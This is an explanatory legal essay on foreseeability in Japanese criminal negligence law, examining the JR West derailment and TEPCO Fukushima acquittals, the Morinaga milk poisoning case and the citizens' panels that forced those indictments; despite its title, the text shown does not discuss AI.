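# The TEPCO and JR West acquittals and criminal liability for rare catastrophes, including those caused by AI

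## Negligence and foreseeability in Japanese criminal law

On 12 June 2017 the Supreme Court of Japan upheld the acquittal of three former presidents of the West Japan Railway Company (JR West) over a derailment on the Fukuchiyama Line that killed 106 passengers in April 2005. On 5 March 2025 it upheld the acquittal of two former vice-presidents of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear disaster of March 2011. All five had been charged with professional negligence causing death or injury. In both cases the judges found that the prosecution had not proved the danger was foreseeable in the sense that criminal negligence requires.

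Neither decision changed the law. In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, a commentary on the TEPCO decision, the criminal law scholar Maeda Masahide (2025) wrote that the outcome was to be expected from earlier case law. Maeda (2017) had likewise concluded in *ＪＲ西日本脱線転覆事故と死傷結果の予見可能性*, a commentary on the railway case, that a conviction would not have fitted the existing standards.

### Article 211 and its two duties

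Article 211 of Japan's Penal Code makes it an offence to cause death or injury by failing to take the care that a *gyōmu* requires. The word covers paid work and other regular activities. English translations use "professional" or, more literally, "in the pursuit of social activities". According to Wikipedia's *Murder in Japanese law*, the maximum sentence is five years in prison or a fine of ¥1,000,000, compared with a maximum fine of ¥500,000 for causing a death by ordinary negligence. The prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant intended any harm, but it has to prove that the defendant broke a duty of care and that the breach caused the death or injury.

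Only individuals can commit this offence. Maeda thought few people would dispute that JR West's safety work had fallen short of what people expect of a large railway. But the courts said that criminal negligence concerns a duty which criminal law places on an individual, so the company's shortcomings could not make up for a gap in the case against its presidents.

Maeda defines negligence as inattention, meaning that the defendant could have foreseen the result by concentrating and could then have acted to prevent it, but did not. The duty of care therefore has two parts, a duty to foresee the harm and a duty to avoid it. A defendant has no duty to foresee harm that an ordinary person could not have foreseen, or to avoid harm that nobody could have avoided.

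Courts examine the two duties together. The prosecution must name the specific step that the defendant should have taken to avoid the harm, such as installing a device or stopping a reactor. The judges then consider whether the defendant could have foreseen enough to be obliged to take that step. Maeda (2023), in *東電原発事故刑事控訴審*, a commentary on the TEPCO appeal, explains that the prosecution cannot just allege that a company president ought to have prevented accidents somehow, because the court has to identify a definite act or omission. Maeda quotes Justice Onuki Yoshinobu, who wrote in a supplementary opinion to the 2017 decision that how much foreseeability suffices depends on the facts of the case and is relative to the duty at issue.

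### Concrete foreseeability and the intermediate event

Japanese courts require concrete foreseeability, which means that the defendant must have been able to foresee the harm and the essential part of how it came about. Knowing that trains sometimes crash is not enough to convict the head of a railway, who would otherwise be guilty after almost every fatal accident. But the defendant need not have been able to foresee every detail. As Maeda notes, nobody asks whether the defendant could have foreseen that a given passenger would die on a given day at a given minute.

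Maeda argues that courts use "the essential part of how it came about" to decide whether the harm was foreseeable, not as an additional requirement. A judge often has trouble saying directly whether a death was foreseeable, because many steps lie between the defendant's decision and the death. The judge then picks an intermediate event that would lead any ordinary person who foresaw it to foresee the deaths as well, and examines whether the defendant could have foreseen that event. In the JR West case, that event was a derailment. An executive who could foresee a passenger train derailing could also foresee passengers dying, so the prosecution did not have to prove foresight of anything later in the chain. The TEPCO judges similarly concentrated on whether the executives could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the ten-metre ground on which the plant's main site stood.

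The method is less decisive than it seems, because a court can describe the event broadly or narrowly. The lawyers prosecuting the JR West presidents argued that it was enough to know that a train will derail if its driver goes far too fast. The Supreme Court held that this general knowledge was not enough to establish the duty alleged in the charge, which was to order the installation of an automatic train stop (equipment that brakes a train automatically) at one particular curve. For that duty to exist, the presidents had to have been able to recognise that curve as especially dangerous. Under the broad description, they might well have been convicted. Half a century earlier, in a case about baby milk, two courts reached opposite results about the same accident after describing what had to be foreseen in different ways.

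### The Morinaga case and the sense-of-unease theory

In the summer of 1955 infants across western Japan fell ill after drinking powdered milk from the Tokushima factory of Morinaga Milk Industry. Nakajima Takako's doctoral thesis on the case, *科学技術のリスク評価における非専門家の役割* (2013), gives the official toll as more than 100 deaths and more than 10,000 poisonings. The factory had been adding disodium phosphate, one part to 10,000 parts of raw milk, to help the powder dissolve. From 1953 it ordered the chemical from a local dealer without specifying a grade or saying what it was for, and the dealer supplied an ungraded industrial product. Nobody reported any harm for two years. In April 1955 a wholesaler further up the supply chain began passing off reprocessed waste from an alumina works as disodium phosphate. This substance contained 4.2 to 6.3 per cent arsenic, and the factory put it into the milk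 without testing it.

Prosecutors charged the factory manager and the head of the production section with professional negligence, but the Tokushima District Court acquitted them both in October 1963. The court reasoned that ordinary disodium phosphate contained very little arsenic, whether or not it carried a grade, and that nobody ordering it could have predicted receiving something as unusual as the reprocessed waste. It also held that the factory was entitled to trust its dealer after two years of trouble-free deliveries.

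In March 1966 the Takamatsu High Court quashed the acquittals and sent the case back. Its judges agreed that nobody could have foreseen that particular compound, but they thought the lower court was wrong to look for that. They reasoned that buyers know the wrong goods sometimes come, so the defendants could have foreseen that an order for industrial disodium phosphate might bring in some other substance. Since the defendants could not know what it would be, they could not rule out poison. Nakajima sees this broader description of what had to be foreseen as the decisive difference between the two judgments. The factory could also have avoided the danger cheaply, by ordering the grade defined in the national pharmacopoeia or a laboratory reagent, or by testing each container before use.

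The High Court explained foreseeability through an everyday feeling of unease. It reasoned that people readily eat what a manufacturer has made as food but hesitate over a substance made for some other purpose, and that a food maker who adds such a substance should feel at least slightly uneasy. In the passage Maeda quotes, the judges wrote that this unease was itself the foresight of danger at issue in the case.

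The defence appealed, arguing among other things that the High Court had not required concrete foreseeability and so had departed from precedent. The Supreme Court (1969) rejected that argument. It read the High Court's judgment as finding that the danger was foreseeable, because a buyer who asked simply for "disodium phosphate" could foresee that they might receive a chemical with a high arsenic content. The case returned to Tokushima, where in November 1973, eighteen years after the indictment, the District Court acquitted the factory manager and sentenced the head of the production section to three years in prison, then the maximum. According to Nakajima, the judges called the poisoning a man-made disaster that resulted from saving a little trouble.

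Fujiki Hideo, a criminal law scholar at the University of Tokyo, developed the High Court's remark into a general account of negligence, the sense-of-unease theory (*kigukan-setsu*), in a 1969 book. Under this theory, a vague fear is enough foreseeability to require precautions, provided that one cannot dismiss the danger as non-existent. The theory reversed the trend in Japanese scholarship. After the war, many scholars had shifted the emphasis from foreseeing harm to avoiding it, to protect useful activities such as driving. They held that someone who took the accepted minimum of care was not negligent, even if an accident was foreseeable. From about 1965, as pollution cases multiplied, supporters of the new theory kept the emphasis on avoidance but demanded far more care. Maeda points out that the two positions have the same structure and differ only in how much care they require.

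Japanese courts have not adopted Fujiki's theory, and the Supreme Court gave them little reason to in 1969, when it treated the Morinaga case as an ordinary instance of foreseeable danger. The evidence supports that reading fairly well, because the head of the production section had more to go on than a vague fear. Nakajima records that most witnesses from the chemical and food trades thought it unwise to put the ungraded product into food, although they knew that it normally contained hardly any arsenic. Morinaga's head office had told its factories to use the pharmacopoeia grade or, failing that, a first-grade reagent.

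The prosecuting lawyers in the JR West case relied on the general knowledge that speeding trains derail, which was close to asking for Fujiki's standard. The Supreme Court rejected the argument briefly, noting that no law required automatic train stops on curves and that most railways had not installed them there. Maeda explains the reasoning behind such a refusal more fully. He concedes that there was unease that a train might sooner or later enter the curve too fast, but he calls this a very low degree of foreseeability, too low to oblige anyone to install an automatic train stop there. Nearly every accident in a dangerous business would meet such a standard, so it does little to distinguish negligence from bad luck. In the 2023 TEPCO appeal, the Tokyo High Court relied on the principle that criminal liability depends on fault, which implies that nobody has a duty to avoid dangers greater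 than the foreseen result. Commenting on that ruling, Maeda wrote that if Fujiki's theory means shutting a nuclear plant whenever an expert mentions the slightest danger, it is plainly wrong and little better than a bare preference for more punishment.

That is a harsh version of the theory, and it still has defenders. One is Funayama Yasunori, whom Maeda remembers in *社会の変化と過失犯論の展開* as Fujiki's close and trusted pupil. In 2015, Funayama and the lawyer Furukawa Motoharu published a book on whether the Fukushima disaster could be left without a trial. Maeda thinks the theory also lay behind the case against the TEPCO executives, which was made by the designated attorneys, lawyers appointed by a court to act as prosecutors.

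Their best argument is that if only concrete knowledge counts, an executive who commissions no safety studies can foresee less than a diligent one and so owes a lesser duty of care. Maeda finds this considerably persuasive. He writes that if the operator of a nuclear plant had run no earthquake and tsunami simulations, or had set up no department to collect warnings, a conviction for the resulting deaths would be quite conceivable. Fujiki had also proposed judging the conduct of the company as a whole first, then distributing the blame among its officers by rank, with the president bearing more than subordinates. The prevailing view in Japan still separates an individual's criminal liability from the firm's social responsibility.

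### The sliding scale

Maeda thinks the choice between theories matters less than the weighing that courts do whichever theory they say they follow. In his account, courts weigh the value of the activity, the gravity of the expected harm, how foreseeable that harm was, and how demanding a duty of avoidance the public expects. In the 2017 commentary he adds how feasible and how easy the avoidance measure was. Courts require less foreseeability when the expected harm is grave, and more when the activity is valuable or the measure is burdensome. Maeda likens this weighing to the principle of proportionality.

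Suppose a guest tells the manager of a ten-storey hotel that the lift made a grinding noise. A falling lift would kill people and an engineer's visit takes an afternoon, so one complaint may well oblige the manager to call an engineer. It does not oblige the manager to close the hotel for a month and replace every lift. If the engineer reports a frayed cable, the manager must take the lift out of service at once. If the same lift were in a hospital and were the only way to bring patients to the operating theatre, stopping it would also endanger lives, so the hospital's manager could reasonably wait for firmer evidence than the hotel's manager. The intermediate event, the fall of the lift, is the same in every version, and only the required degree of foreseeability changes. The prosecution would also have to prove that the measure would have worked, because failing to call an engineer did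 not cause the deaths if the engineer would have found nothing wrong.

The Tokyo High Court reasoned this way about Fukushima. It regarded stopping a nuclear plant as a heavy measure for a company legally required to supply electricity, so it required a high degree of foreseeability.

The obvious objection to such a weighing is that nobody can predict its outcome. The considerations have no common unit and no fixed weights, and a person who may go to prison for a decision ought to be able to know, when making it, whether it is a crime. Maeda himself holds that the balance, including the weight of each element, follows the public's sense of right and wrong. In his account, the scholarly theories merely followed public opinion as it moved towards leniency in the early post-war years and towards severity once pollution became a national concern. Lawful conduct could thus become criminal within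 a decade without any change in the statute.

It is also unclear how a judge finds out what the public thinks. The designated attorneys in the TEPCO case argued that people demand absolute safety from nuclear plants. Maeda answered that a court has to look for common ground among people's differing views, and that the attorneys were refusing to do so. Scholars disagree as well. Maeda quotes Yasuda Takuto, who wrote that criminal law allows no permissible risk for plants whose accidents cause irreparable harm. Maeda adds that Yasuda did not mean to rule out weighing altogether.

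In practice, the courts have relied on facts that a defendant could look up. In the JR West case, they considered what the regulations required and what other railways did. In the TEPCO case, they considered how far government bodies had included the earthquake warning in their own plans. This makes the standard easier to predict, but it also means that an executive who was slow to take a danger seriously has a stronger defence if the rest of the industry and its regulators were equally slow.

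## How citizens' panels brought the cases to trial

Public prosecutors declined to charge the three JR West presidents and the TEPCO executives. The cases reached court only because, in each one, a Prosecution Review Commission of eleven citizens drawn by lot voted twice to charge them. The TEPCO panel also rejected the idea that the regulator's slowness excused the company's own delay.

### From complaint to forced indictment

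The commissions date from 1948, when the occupation authorities proposed either elected prosecutors or a grand jury to make Japanese prosecution more democratic. The legal scholar Hirayama Mari (2020), in *検察審査会の強制起訴制度施行後11年と今後の展望を考える*, describes how Japanese officials resisted both ideas and offered the commissions as a compromise. For sixty years a commission could only advise prosecutors to reconsider. A 2004 amendment, in force since 21 May 2009, made a commission's second vote for indictment binding.

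A review begins after a prosecutor has decided not to charge someone. The victim or anyone who filed a criminal complaint may apply for one. If the victim died, the victim's spouse, parents, children or siblings may apply. The law sets no deadline and excludes no type of offence, and a commission can also open a review on its own initiative. Its members come from the electoral roll and serve for six months.

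A majority of six can find that the decision not to charge was proper, which ends the case, or that it was unjust, which obliges the prosecutor to reconsider. If eight of the eleven members vote that an indictment is appropriate, the prosecutor must also reconsider, and a second review follows if the prosecutor again refuses to charge or does nothing for three months (the prosecutor can ask for more time). In the second review, the members must take advice from a lawyer and hear the prosecutor's reasons. If eight of them vote to charge, the result is a forced indictment. A court then appoints the designated attorneys, who file the charge and argue it at trial.

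Few cases get that far. In 2025, the commissions completed first reviews of 2,220 suspects and found an indictment appropriate for two, according to court statistics. Prosecutors who have to reconsider a decision not to charge usually stand by it. In 2018, by Hirayama's figures, they went on to charge 21 of the 104 suspects whose cases they had to reconsider.

### The JR West votes

Prosecutors in Kobe charged Yamazaki Masao over the derailment on 8 July 2009, less than two months after the binding vote was introduced. Yamazaki had been the executive responsible for safety. According to Maeda, part of the prosecutors' case was that he had known of an earlier derailment on the Hakodate Line and had remarked that an automatic train stop could prevent such accidents. They did not charge the three presidents he had reported to.

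On 22 October 2009 the Kobe First Prosecution Review Commission found that all three presidents should be indicted. The prosecutors refused again on 4 December, and on 26 March 2010 the commission voted a second time to charge them. The derailment therefore led to two prosecutions, one of Yamazaki by professional prosecutors and one of the presidents by designated attorneys. The professionals had charged Yamazaki because they thought their case against him was the strongest, but the Kobe District Court acquitted him in January 2012. The presidents won at all three levels of court.

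### The TEPCO votes

People affected by the nuclear disaster filed criminal complaints against TEPCO executives and others. Prosecutors in Fukushima transferred the case to Tokyo, where prosecutors declined on 9 September 2013 to charge any of the 42 people. Because of the transfer, the citizens' panel that reviewed this decision was in Tokyo rather than Fukushima.

The complainants applied for a review in October 2013 and narrowed their case to six executives. On 23 July 2014 the Tokyo Fifth Prosecution Review Commission found an indictment appropriate for three of them: the former chairman Katsumata Tsunehisa and the former vice-presidents Takekuro Ichiro and Muto Sakae. For a fourth, the former managing director Komori Akio, it found only that the decision not to charge him was unjust, a finding that cannot lead to a forced indictment. Komori had known of the tsunami estimate but seemed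 to have lacked the authority to decide on a response. The commission agreed with the prosecutors' decision not to charge the other two executives, who had no relevant authority.

The prosecutors refused again on 22 January 2015. On 17 July 2015 the commission voted for the second time to charge Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto. Members serve for six months, so none of them had taken part in the first vote a year earlier, and at least sixteen citizens in total had supported an indictment. The designated attorneys filed the charge in February 2016, almost five years after the disaster, and the trial opened in June 2017. According to AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025), it was the only criminal trial to arise from the accident. The charge concerned the deaths of more than forty hospital patients who had to be evacuated.

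### What the citizens thought foreseeable

*徹底した再捜査と起訴を求める上申書* (2014), by the complainants' lawyers Kawai Hiroyuki, Yasuda Yukio and Kaido Yuichi, quotes the commission's reasoning at length. The prosecutors had asked whether the executives could concretely foresee a tsunami large enough to rise far above the ten-metre ground, flood the buildings and disable the emergency power supply, and concluded that this would be hard to establish. The citizens on the commission objected that nobody can predict exactly when and where an earthquake or tsunami will strike. They thought it enough that the executives could have recognised a tsunami as one that a nuclear operator needs to guard against.

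The prosecutors and the citizens' panel both called their test concrete foreseeability, but the prosecutors asked how good the evidence was that such a tsunami would come, while the panel asked whether a responsible nuclear company with that evidence would have prepared for it. If such a company would have prepared, the executives' duty to act is already established, and foreseeability adds little as a separate requirement.

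The citizens reasoned from the scale of the possible harm. They pointed to Chernobyl and to a Supreme Court ruling on the Ikata nuclear plant, which held that safety reviews exist to prevent even the most improbable disaster. Their reasoning was close to the sense-of-unease theory and directly connected to it. Kawai and his colleagues had sent the commission an article by Furukawa Motoharu, a former prosecutor who later wrote with Funayama, a pupil of Fujiki, and they credited the article with helping to produce the decision. Still, the citizens wanted more than a vague fear, and wrote that an operator should respond humbly to predictions that have a basis.

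The citizens were referring to the 2002 long-term assessment, in which a government earthquake body put the chance of a large tsunami earthquake along the Japan Trench at about 20 per cent within thirty years. In 2008 a calculation based on it gave a tsunami height of 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. Muto first asked for studies of possible countermeasures, then referred the assessment to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers for further examination. The citizens called this stalling. TEPCO's estimate that a tsunami above ten metres would come once in 10,000 to 100,000 years did not persuade them either, because the company used similarly rare earthquake shaking in its seismic checks.

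The prosecutors had also noted that the regulator never told TEPCO to act on the assessment, and that other power companies had not fully adopted it. The citizens answered that the operator bears the first responsibility for safety. They thought both the regulators and the company had come to treat 15.7 metres as a number to manage, with little sense that people's lives were in danger. The courts later agreed with the prosecutors on this point.

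The prosecutors and the citizens also disagreed about measures to avoid the accident. The prosecutors estimated that moving batteries and laying the necessary cables would have taken more than three years, including permits. The citizens found no clear basis for that estimate and named quicker steps, such as keeping power-supply vehicles on high ground and making the buildings watertight. They also suggested that a plant whose safety is in doubt should shut down until it is shown to be safe. According to Kawai and colleagues, in *東京電力役員の強制起訴を求める上申書* (2015), the prosecutors explained their second refusal by saying that countermeasures might or might not have prevented the accident. Such doubt about causation is a serious problem in a criminal case, and the commission's remark that the measures would at least have reduced the damage does not fully resolve it.

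### The record since 2009

Hirayama lists nine forced indictments up to June 2020, involving thirteen defendants. The table adds the final outcome of the TEPCO case.

| Defendants | Subject of the charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy head of a police station | Crush on a footbridge in Akashi | Dismissal, because the time limit for prosecution had expired |
| Three former JR West presidents | Fukuchiyama Line derailment | Acquittal |
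| One defendant in Okinawa | Fraud involving unlisted shares | Acquittal |
| Ozawa Ichiro, politician | Political funding | Acquittal |
| Captain of a Chinese fishing boat | Collision near the Senkaku Islands | Dismissal, because the captain had returned to China |
| Town mayor in Tokushima Prefecture | Assault on an employee | Conviction, with a penalty of ¥9,000 |
| Golf course operator | Sexual assault on a student | Acquittal |
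| Judo instructor in Matsumoto | Injury to a child | Conviction, with a suspended one-year sentence |
| Three former TEPCO executives | Fukushima Daiichi disaster | Acquittal of two; dismissal for Katsumata, who died |

The Akashi case was among the earliest uses of the panels' new power to bring cases to trial. It arose from a crush in July 2001 that killed eleven people, which the defendant was accused of failing to prevent. The Japan Times article *improving inquest panel system* (2010) cited it and the JR West case as widely reported examples.

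Of the thirteen defendants, eight were acquitted, two were convicted, and three had their cases dismissed. Neither conviction involved a large organisation or a rare danger. A tenth forced indictment followed in July 2020, when a commission in Kokura voted to charge someone with defamation over false posts about a fatal road-rage incident. The court statistics show one further vote to indict, against one suspect in 2023, and none in 2024 or 2025. Commissions have voted to indict 16 of the 66 suspects whose cases have gone to a second review since 2009 (suspects are counted once for each review).

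Two of the thirteen defendants were convicted, a very low rate in a country where, by Hirayama's figures, about 97 per cent of contested trials end in conviction. But a low rate was to be expected, because prosecutors had already rejected all of these cases. Hirayama points out that almost any result can be taken to vindicate the prosecutors, whether the commissions seldom vote to indict or indict often and the courts acquit. Hirayama also suspects that the acquittals have discouraged later commissions, though the only evidence is that votes to indict became rarer after 2015.

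### Whether the trials were worth holding

Japanese prosecutors charge people only when they see a high prospect of conviction. Critics say the commissions put people through a trial on evidence that fell short of this standard. A few weeks after the final TEPCO ruling, *Mandatory Indictment System* (The Japan News, 2025) reported growing calls for a review of the system, because defendants often spend years in uncertainty and many are then acquitted.

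The TEPCO case supports the complaint about delay. Nine years passed between the indictment and the Supreme Court's decision. Katsumata, whom the district court had acquitted in 2019, died in October 2024 while the case was still open. The case reached the Supreme Court because the designated attorneys appealed. The court found that their arguments were not proper grounds for an appeal, but it still examined the case on its own authority.

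The procedure also favored complainants over suspects. Hirayama cites the scholar Kawasaki Hideaki, who objects that suspects who have persuaded a prosecutor not to charge them can have that decision overturned in a review where they have no guaranteed right to be heard. In July 2014 the commission's staff asked the complainants a question, and Kawai and colleagues noted with satisfaction that their written answer appeared in the decision.

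Citizens and prosecutors accepted much the same chronology and disagreed mainly about the legal standard to apply to it, not about whether the evidence was too weak. After the 2014 vote, one senior prosecutor involved in the investigation told a newspaper that the facts could support a different conclusion, depending on how they were assessed. Judges had already largely settled this kind of disagreement, in the railway case among others, and the prosecutors correctly predicted what they would say about Fukushima. That weakens the argument for having judges settle it in public.

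Defenders of the system, including the scholars Mitsui Makoto and Goto Akira, hoped it would weaken the assumption that anyone charged must be guilty, and would move the real examination of a case into the courtroom. The main benefit for the complainants was disclosure. Prosecutors who met them in Fukushima in February 2015 refused to discuss individual witnesses or the content of the investigation, and the commissions' case records are closed to freedom-of-information requests. But a trial was open to anyone who could get a seat, and Hirayama recommends the detailed account by journalists from the broadcaster NHK, who attended every hearing.

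This defence is stronger for testimony than for documents. A government investigation committee had already established most of the facts the commission relied on in 2014, including the 15.7-metre calculation. The government released more of that committee's interview records in December 2014, before the second vote, and a journalist's book on the ignored tsunami warnings was already in print. The warning was therefore known before the trial, which added a public record of witnesses answering questions from both sides. That record was valuable to the people who had lost their homes, but it is hard to justify prosecuting three individuals for nine years mainly to obtain it.

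### Proposals for reform

The Japan News proposed narrowing the range of cases open to forced indictment. Without that change, the delays and acquittals would presumably continue. Kawasaki would keep the panels' power to force indictments but give suspects a right to take part in the review, with a lawyer and access to the prosecutors' evidence. This seems the better answer to the unfairness in the TEPCO review, since the citizens would hear both sides and could still disagree with prosecutors.

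Other proposals concern the lawyers. In 2016 the Japan Federation of Bar Associations asked for legal advisers at the first review whenever a case depends on difficult questions of law or evidence. Commissions appointed one for only 43 of the 2,329 suspects whose first reviews ended in 2018. The federation also wanted to abolish the cap on designated attorneys' fees. These attorneys take on enormous cases for modest pay and depend on the police and prosecutors for any further investigation. In 2014 Kawai and his colleagues urged the prosecutors to bring the TEPCO case themselves, arguing that lawyers with other clients would struggle with such a large case.

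A much smaller change is now under consideration. On 12 November 2026 the Ministry of Justice published draft amendments to eleven cabinet orders, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *刑事手続のIT化、関係11政令の整備案* (2026). One of them would allow the commissions to question witnesses by video link. The ministry is taking comments until 12 December.

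## The JR West trials: one dangerous curve among two thousand

At about 9.18 a.m. on 25 April 2005, a seven-car rapid train on JR West's Fukuchiyama Line entered a curve near Amagasaki station, west of Osaka, at about 115 km/h. The speed limit on the curve was 70 km/h. The first two cars tipped over and hit a block of flats beside the track, and three more derailed behind them. The accident killed 106 passengers and the driver. The indictments listed 493 injured passengers, while The Japan Times reported 562 people injured.

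The driver had overshot the stop at Itami by about 72 metres and left 80 seconds late. He accelerated to 123 or 124 km/h on the next straight, then coasted. Drivers on this service normally began braking just after Tsukaguchi, the last station before the curve, but he did not brake until the train was entering the curve. The judges called this abnormal driving in their judgment on JR West's former safety chief, published by Courts of Japan. The deciding question in both prosecutions was whether the company's executives should have protected passengers against such driving.

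### A curve that could overturn a train

Until December 1996 this curve had a radius of 600 metres and a limit of 95 km/h. JR West then rebuilt the approach to Amagasaki so that Fukuchiyama Line trains could cross the Tokaido Line on a bridge and run on to a new underground line. The new curve had a radius of 304 metres and a limit of 70 km/h. Halving the radius roughly doubled a train's sideways acceleration at any given speed, and a commuter train would overturn at about 105 to 110 km/h. The limit on the approach, more than four kilometres of nearly straight track, was 120 km/h. A driver who kept to that limit but forgot to brake for the curve could therefore overturn the train.

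Engineers could already calculate this risk with a formula that Kunieda published in 1972. It gives the share of the weight on a car's inner wheels that centrifugal force, vibration and wind remove. At a value of 1, the inner wheels carry no weight and the car starts to tip. Rules introduced after the accident treat 0.9 as dangerous. For a train entering this curve at 120 km/h, the value is 1.33, of which centrifugal force alone accounts for 1.00. Only two JR West curves are known to have higher values.

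An automatic train stop (ATS) that checked speed would have prevented the accident. The basic equipment, which Japan's national railway installed across the country after a fatal accident in 1962, only guarded against drivers passing red signals. The improved type, in use from 1987, can also slow a train before a curve. In one version, a transponder on the track sends the train the distance to the curve and its speed limit, and the onboard equipment brakes if the train is going too fast to slow down in time. In another, two devices on the track measure how long the train takes to travel between them, and the emergency brake comes on if the train is going too fast.

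The train carried the onboard equipment for both versions, but the curve had no trackside equipment for either. The Kobe District Court found that either version would have slowed the train to near the speed limit, and that the trackside equipment for the curve would have cost between ¥800,000 and ¥1.2 million. JR West had decided in September 2003 to fit the improved ATS on this part of the line. It came into use in June 2005, two months after the accident.

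### Yamazaki and the Hakodate derailment

Yamazaki Masao headed JR West's safety office from 1993 and its railway operations from June 1996, until he left the company in June 1998. Prosecutors asked for a three-year sentence, arguing that he should have singled out this curve and ordered ATS for it between December 1996 and his departure. They also alleged that he knew the curve was dangerous, which is harder to prove than that he should have known.

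Part of their case relied on the new curve and the new timetable. On its busiest lines, JR West was fitting ATS to curves with a radius below 450 metres, and the rebuilding reduced this curve's radius to well below that. In March 1997 the company raised the number of rapid trains towards Amagasaki from 34 to 94 a day. The rest of their case concerned a derailment in Hokkaido.

On 4 December 1996, less than three weeks before the new curve opened, a freight train on the Hakodate Line gathered speed down a long slope while its driver was barely conscious. It entered a curve with a 300-metre radius at about 118 km/h, almost twice the limit, and twenty wagons derailed. The radius and speed were close to those at Amagasaki eight years later. On 25 December Yamazaki attended a meeting whose papers listed this derailment as an accident that the improved ATS could have prevented.

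The judges gave the document much less weight than the prosecutors did. The entry appeared in an appendix comparing two types of ATS, attached to a proposal for the Kyoto and Kobe lines, and did not specify where to install either type. The judges also reviewed the six derailments since 1961 in which a train of the national railway or its successors had taken a curve too fast. Five happened on downhill stretches of quiet lines, where a locomotive or freight wagons tipped over. In the sixth, an express derailed towards the inside of an uphill curve without overturning. No railway fitted ATS to its curves in response to the Hakodate accident, not even JR Hokkaido, which owned the track.

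The downhill slope is a weaker distinction than the judges made it. It explains how the freight train reached 118 km/h, but a passenger train approaching Amagasaki could legally reach that speed on the flat. The timetable helps Yamazaki more. JR West had lengthened the fastest run from Itami to Amagasaki from 4 minutes 50 seconds to 6 minutes, so in 1997 drivers needed to reach only about 100 km/h, too slow to overturn on the curve. Later timetables used up this margin, and by 2005 the schedule for the train that crashed had no spare time. Yamazaki had left seven years before.

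There was also no evidence that anyone had warned him. The prosecutors themselves argued that nobody at JR West had considered whether this curve needed ATS, and none of the drivers who testified about working the line in those years said they had feared overturning there. On the day of the accident, JR West announced an overturning speed of 133 km/h. This was about 25 km/h too high because the calculation assumed empty cars and left out vibration. Since JR West made this mistake even after the crash, it is unlikely to have given its safety chief the right figure years earlier.

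In their closing argument the prosecutors made a weaker claim, that it was enough for Yamazaki to foresee a driver entering the curve too fast for some reason, sooner or later. The judges accepted that this was foreseeable in a sense, but thought it hardly different from a feeling of unease. Because the foreseeability was so weak, and no rule or industry practice guided him, they found that he had not broken a criminal duty by failing to pick out one curve. They added that one could fairly criticise him for lacking foresight, and that JR West's risk analysis had fallen below the standard expected of a leading railway.

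The court acquitted Yamazaki on 11 January 2012, and the prosecution then gave up its appeal (Kitagawa 2014, *Railway Accidents and the power of prosecution*).

### The three presidents

Ide Masataka was president of JR West from 1992 to 1997, Nanya Shojiro until April 2003, and Kakiuchi Takeshi until February 2006. After a citizens' panel voted twice to charge them, the designated attorneys alleged that each should have told the head of railway operations to put ATS on this curve. They said Ide should have done so when the company rebuilt the curve, Nanya soon after taking office, and Kakiuchi in 2003, when the company approved ATS for the line and could have given the curve priority.

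The Kobe District Court acquitted all three on 27 September 2013, although it found, according to The Japan Times, that the equipment would have been technically and financially easy to install. The Osaka High Court upheld the acquittals on 27 March 2015. Its presiding judge, Yokota Nobuyuki, said the former presidents could not have foreseen the danger, The Japan Times reported. Four judges of the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the final appeal on 12 June 2017.

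The Supreme Court first noted that, before the accident, regulations required ATS to stop trains at red signals but not to check speed or protect curves. The transport ministry changed this only in 2006.

The court then looked at other railways. Only three companies in the JR group, including JR West, and 13 of 113 private railways had fitted ATS on any curves. In Yamazaki's case, the Kobe District Court had found that some of those private railways had placed the equipment where it could not stop a train from entering a curve far too fast. JR East, Nagoya Railway and Kintetsu had fitted ATS on some curves but left others that scored above 1.3 without effective protection.

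The courts treated these omissions as evidence of what an ordinary railway executive would have noticed and done, and rightly did not treat them as proof that the practice was safe. The evidence was strong because many companies with their own engineers had failed to draw the conclusion that the prosecution said was obvious. It would have been weaker if the companies had known of the danger and had all decided to save money.

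Kunieda's formula was more than thirty years old by the time of the accident, but no railway used it to decide which curves needed ATS. JR West mostly relied on radius, which is a poor guide to overturning. Of the 65 curves it had protected by the time Yamazaki left, none scored as high as 0.9.

The presidents were also acquitted because they seldom saw information about the danger of individual curves, since JR West left decisions about ATS on curves to the head of railway operations. This reason did not apply to Yamazaki, who had been head of railway operations. His acquittal suggests that the presidents would have been acquitted even without it.

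Finally, JR West had more than 2,000 curves with a radius of 300 metres or less, and nobody in the company had identified this one as more dangerous than the others. The court concluded that the presidents could not have recognised it as especially dangerous.

Singling out this curve was easier than the figure of 2,000 suggests. Those curves resembled this one in radius, but the danger also depended on how fast trains could be going when they reached them. When JR West applied the formula after the accident, it found 24 other unprotected curves where trains were at risk of overturning, and the stricter test in the 2006 rules added 64. An even simpler check would have been to subtract each curve's speed limit from the limit on its approach. The Kobe judgment records only three other unprotected curves on the JR West network where the difference was 50 km/h or more, and two of them were among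 the 24.

JR Central had adopted a similar check in 1998, fitting ATS where trains had to slow by at least 40 km/h. The judges in Yamazaki's case did not think this should have alerted him. He did not know about JR Central's rule, and none of the five curves it covered were later found to be at risk, although trains had to slow by 56 km/h at one of them. That reasoning is fair for someone who left in June 1998, but less convincing for Nanya and Kakiuchi, who between them ran JR West for most of the next seven years and could have asked their staff to find out what a neighbouring company was doing. The Supreme Court said only that the railways' criteria varied and did not always match the actual danger.

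### Why general knowledge was not enough

The designated attorneys had tried to avoid the problem of choosing among curves by relying on the general knowledge that speeding trains derail. They based this argument on earlier convictions over hotel fires.

In decisions on fires at the Kawaji Prince Hotel and the Hotel New Japan, the Supreme Court had reasoned that a hotel always carries some risk of fire, and that poor precautions would allow a fire to spread and kill guests who did not know the building. The managers could foresee those deaths without knowing where or how the fire would start. The attorneys thought the presidents could likewise foresee deaths without knowing why a driver would fail to brake.

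Justice Onuki's supplementary opinion explains why the comparison failed. Drivers do sometimes fail to brake. If knowing this created a duty to install ATS, the duty would apply to a great many curves at once, and enforcing it through criminal punishment would be excessive when neither the law nor industry practice called for ATS there. In the hotel cases, the law already required fire precautions and the managers knew that theirs were inadequate. The president of the Hotel New Japan knew that the ninth and tenth floors lacked sprinklers, and the fire authorities had repeatedly told the hotel to correct its defects.

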